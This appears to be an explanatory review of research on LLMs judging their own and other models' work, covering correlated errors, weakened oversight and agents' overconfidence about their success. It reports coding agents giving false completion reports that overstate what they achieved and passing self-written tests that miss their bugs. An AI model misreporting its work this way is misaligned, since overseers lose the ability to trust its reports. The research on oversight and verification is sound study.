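*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between whether a model answers a question correctly and whether it correctly judges another model's answer to it. Eleven models answered questions and then judged weaker models' answers to the same questions. Holding constant whether the weaker model was right, the correlation between answering and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and above 0.5 in none.

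The results for one judge, Llama 3.1 405B, on a broad set of exam questions help explain why. The table gives the share of its judgments that were correct.

| | The answer it judged was right | The answer it judged was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge had answered correctly | 96% | 60% |
| The judge had answered wrongly | 74% | 31% |

The judge leaned toward approval, so it did well on right answers whether or not it knew the subject. But it caught about twice the share of errors on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't. Some of that difference may arise because errors on hard questions are harder to spot. The bottom right cell is the relevant one for self-judgment, because a model judging its own wrong answer has by definition just failed the question.

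Lin and colleagues propose that the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation by 0.35 on average, as one would expect when the judge compares every answer with its own. On the exam questions, it improved the judgments only for models that got more than half of the questions right. The researchers acknowledge that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a right answer. If the actor and judge are the same model, the method is equivalent to the second attempt in the opening example, and any error that the model repeats will match the reference.

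### Picking the best of its own answers

A judge can also improve a model's answers by rejecting bad ones and making the model try again. If the model keeps answering until the judge approves, its accuracy approaches the share of approved answers that are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure a judge by its verifier gain, which is that share minus the model's accuracy without a judge. In the opening example, the gain is 8 points with the second attempt and 24 points with the independent judge.

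In one study of 37 open models on nine benchmarks, models gained least from judging their own answers, more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to approve their own wrong answers. When one model judged another, it accepted more wrong answers the more similar the two models' solutions were.

The averages probably exaggerate the benefit of changing families. When a strong model judges itself, most of its answers are already right, so there is little to gain, and the errors may be subtle. The average for other families includes many weaker models, whose errors are more common and probably easier to catch. The gains are also small because some models already check their work while answering. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's,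 but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Judges also helped more with Sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics than with factual questions. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that lacks the knowledge will fail at both.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for shared errors on questions about medical images. The models judging the answers didn't know which model had written each one, and the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Judges still accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. A judge may misread the image the same way it did when answering, or it may prefer familiar text, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

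*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives some support to the explanation that doesn't involve bias. The experimenters showed a model wrong answers that it hadn't written, some plausible and some plainly wrong. It readily rejected the plainly wrong ones, so its tendency to approve wrong answers seems to depend on how hard the error is to see.

### Errors that different models share

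A model from another company might catch mistakes that a model misses in its own work. This helps more if the two models fail on different questions, and if they give different wrong answers when both fail.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from choosing wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

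These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. In the opening example, raising the rate of matching wrong answers from 33% to 60% would let five errors through instead of three. At the 60% rate, 12 errors would get through if the judge failed on 20 of the 30 questions the actor got wrong, instead of nine.

A judge that shares errors with the models it grades also distorts comparisons between them. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own and marked right answers wrong when it had missed the question. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

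Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of true-or-false questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For questions with more options, the researchers use the probability that each model gives to every option.

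In one study, nine language models judged free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models from different developers were also more similar to each other. If that trend has continued, current models from different companies may share more errors than the ones in this study.

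Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. The standard was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

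*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a test with clearer answers. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Other results suggest that models' errors differ more than this. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Adding a signal from another model's internal activity also made stable errors easier to detect. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well newer judges could decide whether an agent's work met a list of criteria. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped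 by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

Two judges' errors can be correlated even when their overlap is low. If each judge errs independently on 20% of items, both err on 4% and at least one errs on 36%, so both are wrong on only 11% of the items that either gets wrong. An overlap of 16% to 21% could therefore still be more than chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge model, and the correlation persisted with each vendor's more advanced models. Some of it may come from criteria that leave conventions unstated, in which case better instructions might help more than a different judge.

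### Using another vendor's model as the judge

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much a more independent judge can help. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

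In tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two models each accept 30% of false claims, this would reduce the share that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce that share to 6.8%. A more accurate judge from the same vendor can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another vendor.

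The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was small and inconsistent. The researchers used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one kind, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With the other kind, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

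These models judged fixed claims that none of them had written. A judge from a different model family may help more when it assesses the actor's own answers, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, because a model is most likely to repeat its own errors. Using another model also avoids some self-preference. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that combining disagreement between models with disagreement among one model's repeated answers estimates uncertainty better than repeated answers alone, though the benefit shrinks if the models have similar training data.

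A developer can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds those six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim, so that model's answers are wrong but consistent.

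After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It finds fewer as models become more consistent, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

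## How well agents predict their own success

A coding agent may search a repository, edit several files and run dozens of commands before it hands over a patch, so an estimate of whether it will succeed has to cover all of those steps. Earlier work studied such estimates for single questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and measured two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that its proposed answer is right. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives, from the question alone, that it will answer correctly. If 12 of 20 sampled answers to a question are right, P(IK) should be 60%.

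The models did fairly well on both. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models, although models tended to find their own answers more plausible. Models judged an answer better after seeing several of their other attempts. For P(IK), the researchers added an output to the model. When trained only on trivia, this output partly predicted which mathematics and coding questions the model would get right, but its percentages were poorly calibrated.

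A model that predicts its own success may only be predicting how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. The models therefore had some self-knowledge, but the general difficulty of the questions could account for much of their predictions. This could also be true of agents predicting their own success.

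### Ways to obtain a confidence

A program can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. This requires no extra computation from the model, but most companies don't release these probabilities for closed models. The probabilities can also be misleading when a model reasons before it answers. By the time it writes the answer, it has usually already chosen that answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not it is right.

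Asking for a percentage chance of success works with any model. Sampling several attempts and measuring how much they agree also works, but it requires running the whole task several times and misses mistakes that the model repeats.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters. The models answered hard research questions by searching the web and stated their confidence at every step. The percentage stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat the token-based measures in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For two of the models, the researchers also measured agreement among eight attempts. Agreement did slightly better than the stated percentage on expert exam questions and worse on the two sets of web-browsing questions.

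The percentages were still far too high, averaging 65% at the end, but only about 31% of the models' attempts had succeeded. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for three other prompting methods. Their scores were useful for ranking attempts but not as probabilities.

Researchers can also train a small program to predict success from a model's internal activity. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that this worked better than confidence measures based on the model's output, though the paper tested only small open models.

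### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

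Before the work, this agent saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch. It could read files at every stage but not run the tests. The table gives the average predicted success and the AUROC at each stage. The actual success rates were 35% for GPT, 22% for Gemini and 27% for Claude.

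| Stage | GPT: predicted | AUROC | Gemini: predicted | AUROC | Claude: predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 25% of steps | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% of steps | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |

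All three models greatly overestimated the finished patches' chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

For every model, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it, but the differences are well within the margin of error. GPT's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so there is little evidence that it did better than chance at either stage. A reviewer with a finished patch has more information, so it is surprising that the patch gave no measurable help.

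Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work began, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser runs on, and the agent couldn't look up that name. After the work, the reviewing agent noted that the patch added the new value and handled the right software version, judged the logic sound, and estimated an 82% chance of success. The patch failed, and the initial doubt was still valid because nothing in the patch had resolved it. A single case can't show how often this happens.

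The agents' estimates fell as they worked, in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. They fell on successful and failed attempts alike, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. The only statistically significant difference was in the wrong direction, with Claude's estimates falling by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on attempts that failed. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64.

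Claude's estimate then rose from 17% late in the work to 61% for the finished patch, possibly because the patch doesn't include the false starts that appear in the record of the attempt.

The falling estimates also improved calibration but did not help distinguish failures from successes. GPT's calibration error was lowest, at 0.19, after 75% of the steps, because its average estimate had fallen closer to the true success rate of 35%. Its AUROC at that point was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

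### How far to trust the success rates

A patch counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests, but some of those tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, for instance because the tests require details missing from the task description or let incomplete fixes pass. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the models' apparent overconfidence.

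Test errors can't explain all of the overconfidence. If the tests had wrongly failed a good patch on 30 of the 100 tasks, which is close to the worst case, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. These are still below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the reviewers predicted, though only slightly for Claude. The low AUROC values are less certain, because wrong labels move any AUROC toward 0.5.

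Overconfidence also depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A reviewer that kept predicting about a 75% chance of success for every patch would no longer be overconfident on average, but it would be no better at identifying broken patches.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

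Kaddour and colleagues also had the reviewing agent look for bugs before giving an estimate. One task involved another failed patch, which added a missing book identifier to the list of fields the Open Library website retrieves. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

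The instruction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most patches fail, any instruction that makes the reviewing model more pessimistic will bring its estimates closer to the truth. A lower calibration error therefore doesn't prove that the model noticed more problems. The scores become more useful for choosing which patches to check only if they fall more for broken patches than for working ones.

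The researchers therefore compared the drop on working and broken patches:

| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on broken patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT only lowered its estimates across the board. Rescaling its ordinary estimates worked far better than the instruction, reducing the calibration error to 0.01 without a second review. But rescaling requires a record of past outcomes, and a curve fitted to data in which a third of patches work will give misleading estimates when most patches work. Gemini's and Claude's estimates dropped more for broken patches than for working ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. With so few successful patches, however, neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

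The judges overrated other models' patches as well as their own, and Gemini preferred GPT's patches to its own, so favoritism toward their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. That comparison used a sample of only 25.

Asking all three models also gave little protection. Before the work began, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues call this false consensus. Gemini predicted success almost every time, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success, and their low accuracy mostly reflects the same overconfidence. When the models reviewed finished patches to look for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those, so they reached a correct shared verdict in about 17% of all cases, up from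 about 11%. Disagreement became a more useful warning, although the models had also seen a patch this time, unlike when they made their earlier predictions.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An estimate made before the work can match one made after it if both mainly reflect how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a predictor can get a high AUROC just by reflecting task difficulty. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task, of which nine succeed, and ten at a hard task, of which one succeeds. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard one 10%. Of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives successful and failed attempts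 the same estimate.

The first kind of knowledge is enough for a developer choosing which tasks to give an agent, but deciding whether to merge a particular patch requires the second.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten OpenAI and Claude models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. After every tool call, the models estimated their chance of success. The AUROC was clearly higher after the work than at the first step for only four of the ten models, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

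All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which raised the AUROC at first, and then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, which lowered the AUROC again. Kaddour and colleagues instead saw confidence fall during the work. In their experiment, a separate agent read the record and had instructions to watch for signs of confusion, whereas the Sonnet models rated their own unfinished work. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the opposite trends.

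Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models become more cautious after failing. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Each accepted contract earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts and began to make money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time. The models' decisions to accept or decline were broadly sensible given their own estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

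Li and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence becomes useful for predicting success only late in a web search. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often abandon a line of search, and their confidence in that line has little to do with the final answer. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of attempts. Confidence ended 15 points above its earlier average on successful attempts and 6 points below it on failed ones.

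Confidence at the end of an attempt was reliable enough to act on. Flagging every attempt with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. Restarting the task when final confidence was low raised accuracy more than interrupting the agent midway did.

Coding agents change files as they go and switch direction less often, and their confidence was informative sooner. On command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, well above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for finished SWE-bench Pro patches. One likely reason is that the command-line agents had run commands and seen the results, while the patch reviewers could only read. Faulty tests may also have lowered the SWE-bench Pro figures, and a wider spread of difficulty among the command-line tasks could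 have raised the others.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Ordinary training does little to encourage models to report their uncertainty accurately. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 whether it reports 30% or 95% confidence, and it is not penalized for guessing wildly.

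Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for badly stated confidence. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest, at *p*², when its stated confidence *q* equals *p*. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and loses 0.33 on average if it states 95%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

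A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can grow without limit. Under that penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would expect to lose about 0.31 even if it stated its confidence honestly. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several passages, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training produced 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which means the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, the calibration error 0.03 and the AUROC 0.69. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the calibration error with the new reward was 0.21, which is still large but lower than the 0.40 before this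 training and the 0.46 after ordinary training.

An agent that states its confidence at each step has to predict an outcome many steps away. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. The agent stated its confidence with every action, and the reward compared that confidence with how the whole attempt turned out. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

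Much of that fall came from learning that most attempts failed. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of its steps that belonged to successful attempts. The AUROC over the first three steps rose more modestly, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then compared attempts at the same task, to separate the difficulty of a task from the quality of an attempt. Training had taught the agent to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had not clearly improved its ability to tell which attempt at a given task would succeed. In a second game, training did improve these predictions during the first few steps, but the gain faded later in the attempt.

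### What current agents report when they stop

Few agents give a percentage chance of success when they finish. They write a report, and if it says the work is complete and mentions no reservations, the user usually assumes the work is right. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested such reports from nine models, most of them current in late 2026. Each of the 69 projects had 5 to 15 large requests, such as moving a program to a newer version of a language, and the agent had to build on its own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every step, and the researchers classified 2,157 of the final reports.

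| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed after a report of completion with no reservations |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Across the nine models, the chance of failure was only eight points lower when an agent gave such a report. Agents gave one in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed, for an AUROC of about 0.6 if we treat the report as a binary score. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since it admitted gaps in 68% of its failed steps, while none of the seven models from other companies did so in more than 37%.

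Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents. The agents' own records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims examined overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent ran 225 tests successfully, sent its changes to the wrong branch of the project, and reported that it was done.

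An agent's own tests are also a weak guide to its success. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages, and compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of an attempt, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9%, against 47.9% when they failed. In 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, agents did not notice the error they had carried over.

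Zeng and colleagues trace many failures to this kind of checking. An agent that misreads a specification writes tests that contain the same misreading, so its faulty code passes them. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout engine that passed all the public tests but sized some elements wrongly. Only two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Successful attempts at the same steps more often used a standard that the agent had not written. On a project to implement an encryption protocol, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent built an existing conformance test suite from the packages available to it, ran its code against the suite, and fixed the bugs this exposed.

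## Separating the judge from the actor

An agent that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes, so developers may check the work in a separate model call. They can separate the judge from the actor in several ways, each addressing a different cause of bad judgments.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A later turn in the same conversation | The need to write the work and judge it in one reply | The work in the model's own turn, and everything said before it |
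| A fresh context with the same model | The conversation, and the work's place in the model's own turn | The original request, familiar wording, and the model's gaps in knowledge |
| A fresh context without the original instructions | The request too, with any wrong assumptions in it | Familiar wording and the same gaps, with no way to check the work against the request |
| A different instruction, such as "find the bugs" | The invitation to confirm that the work is right | The same context and the same ability to spot mistakes |
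| A different model | Preference for its own text, and errors peculiar to the actor | Errors that both models share |
| A judge that can run tests or use the product | Dependence on reading alone | Faults that the tests don't reach, or that the judge sees and excuses |

A developer can combine these, for instance by having a different model review a patch in a fresh context, with instructions to look for bugs and permission to run the code.

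The first arrangement helps little by itself. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, it made GPT-5's ratings of its own patches only slightly more accurate. A fresh context improved their accuracy more.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

The easiest way to get a fresh context is to open a new session, paste in the finished work and ask for a review. A March 2026 experiment tested this method under the name Cross-Context Review and reported that it caught more errors than reviewing in the original session. Its author later audited the records and withdrew part of that claim. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the corrected figures.

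Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Claude reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

The experiment scored reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall, *R*, is the share of planted errors that the review finds. Then

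$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an artifact contains five planted errors and a review reports ten problems, two of which match planted errors, the review's precision is 20%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 27%. The table shows averages over all the reviews that Song kept.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
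| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.011, after correcting for nine comparisons). Its lead over a single review in the same session was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26 even without the correction).

The original report had also found a significant lead over the single review, but it tested only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. During the audit, Song also found that 92% of the findings in one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Nobody could confirm that a model had written them, so Song excluded the run.

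The correction matters because most developers are deciding where to get a single review: they can ask "Is this right?" in the current session or in a new one. The result that still holds only helps them decide where to ask for a second review, and even that difference may have little to do with the session. Claude's first review in the original session was about as good as the one in a fresh session, so the second review may have scored low because Claude was asked twice.

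The remaining records are also weak, and Song calls them unverified. The program that ran the same-model reviews copied them into files without keeping the raw output or the prompts, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. The scoring is also rough. A finding can count as correct because it identifies the right line, even if it describes a different problem, and a real flaw that nobody planted counts as a false alarm. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, but the scoring program searched for Korean keywords, so it may have underrated them.

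Another reason not to read the small gap as evidence against fresh contexts is that, under the planned prompts, the self-review also received the altered artifact in a user's message. The planted errors were therefore never in Claude's own turn, where models are most lenient. The experiment mainly tested whether removing the earlier conversation helps, and any benefit was too small to detect.

### Why fresh judges look excellent in one study and poor in another

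Results for patches differ far more. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.99 when judging its own patches in a fresh context. The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested also judged their own model's patches in a fresh context, but scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Neither set of judges could run the tests, and the low scores came from newer models, so neither test access nor progress between generations explains the gap.

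The patches were very different, however. Khullar and colleagues had the model write each patch for SWE-bench problems in a single pass, from material in the prompt. Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions are longer and spread over more files, and their patches came from agents that worked for up to about 15 minutes. An agent that can run commands will often find and fix its obvious mistakes before it stops, so the remaining broken patches probably look right to a reader. A patch written in one pass may still contain obvious mistakes.

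Task selection is a less convincing explanation. Khullar and colleagues kept only problems that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, because they wanted wrong patches to be plausible. That should have made judging harder, but the remaining problems may still have been a mixture of ones GPT-5 solved comfortably and ones far beyond it. A judge can score well on such a mixture just by recognizing which problems are hard. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random.

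Faulty tests could also account for part of the gap, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Suppose a perfect judge reviews 100 patches, of which 35 pass the tests, as GPT's did. If the tests wrongly failed 30 good patches, the 65 failures would be 35 bad patches and 30 good ones. The judge would score every passing patch above the bad failures and equal to the good ones. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be (35 + 15)/65, or 0.77. If the tests instead wrongly failed 15 good patches and wrongly passed 15 bad ones, the AUROC would be 0.67.

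All three models scored lower than that, and a broken task doesn't always give a wrong result, so the judges were probably poor as well. But with 100 tasks, the estimates are too rough to show how poor they were.

The two studies are therefore consistent. A fresh context lets a judge use whatever ability it has to recognize a bad patch, and that ability was high for single-pass patches and low for agents' finished work. A developer whose coding agent tests its work before submitting it should expect a result closer to the low one, at least from a judge that only reads.

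### Hiding the draft from the check

A fresh reviewer still reads the work, and a plausible patch may reassure it. An older method keeps the draft out of sight while the model checks the facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model work in four steps:

1. Write a draft answer.
2. Write questions that would test the facts in the draft.
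3. Answer those questions.
4. Revise the draft in light of the answers.

For example, the model lists politicians born in New York and includes Hillary Clinton. It then generates a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago", and removes her name.

The researchers varied the model's context in the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one pass, with the draft in its context. In the factored version, a separate call answered each question without the draft or the other answers in its context. They tested Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The table gives the share of correct names for two kinds of list and a factual accuracy score for short biographies.

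| Method | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint checking | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Factored checking | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped in all three tasks, but by very different amounts. It accounted for seven of the ten points gained on the category lists but only three of the fifteen on the birthplace lists, where most of the gain came from asking the questions at all. A version that answered all the questions together, without the draft, did better on birthplaces, at 36%. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the biography score to 71.4.

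The wording of the questions mattered too. On the category lists, factored checking reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question repeats the claim it tests, so it shows the model part of the draft again.

This method works when a model knows a fact but gets it wrong in a long answer. Llama answered about 70% of the individual questions about birthplaces correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. If the model repeats an error when it answers the individual question, the check won't catch it. The checking also removed some correct answers. In the version where 36% of the remaining names were right, the average number of wrong names in a birthplace list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

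### Changing the instruction or the model

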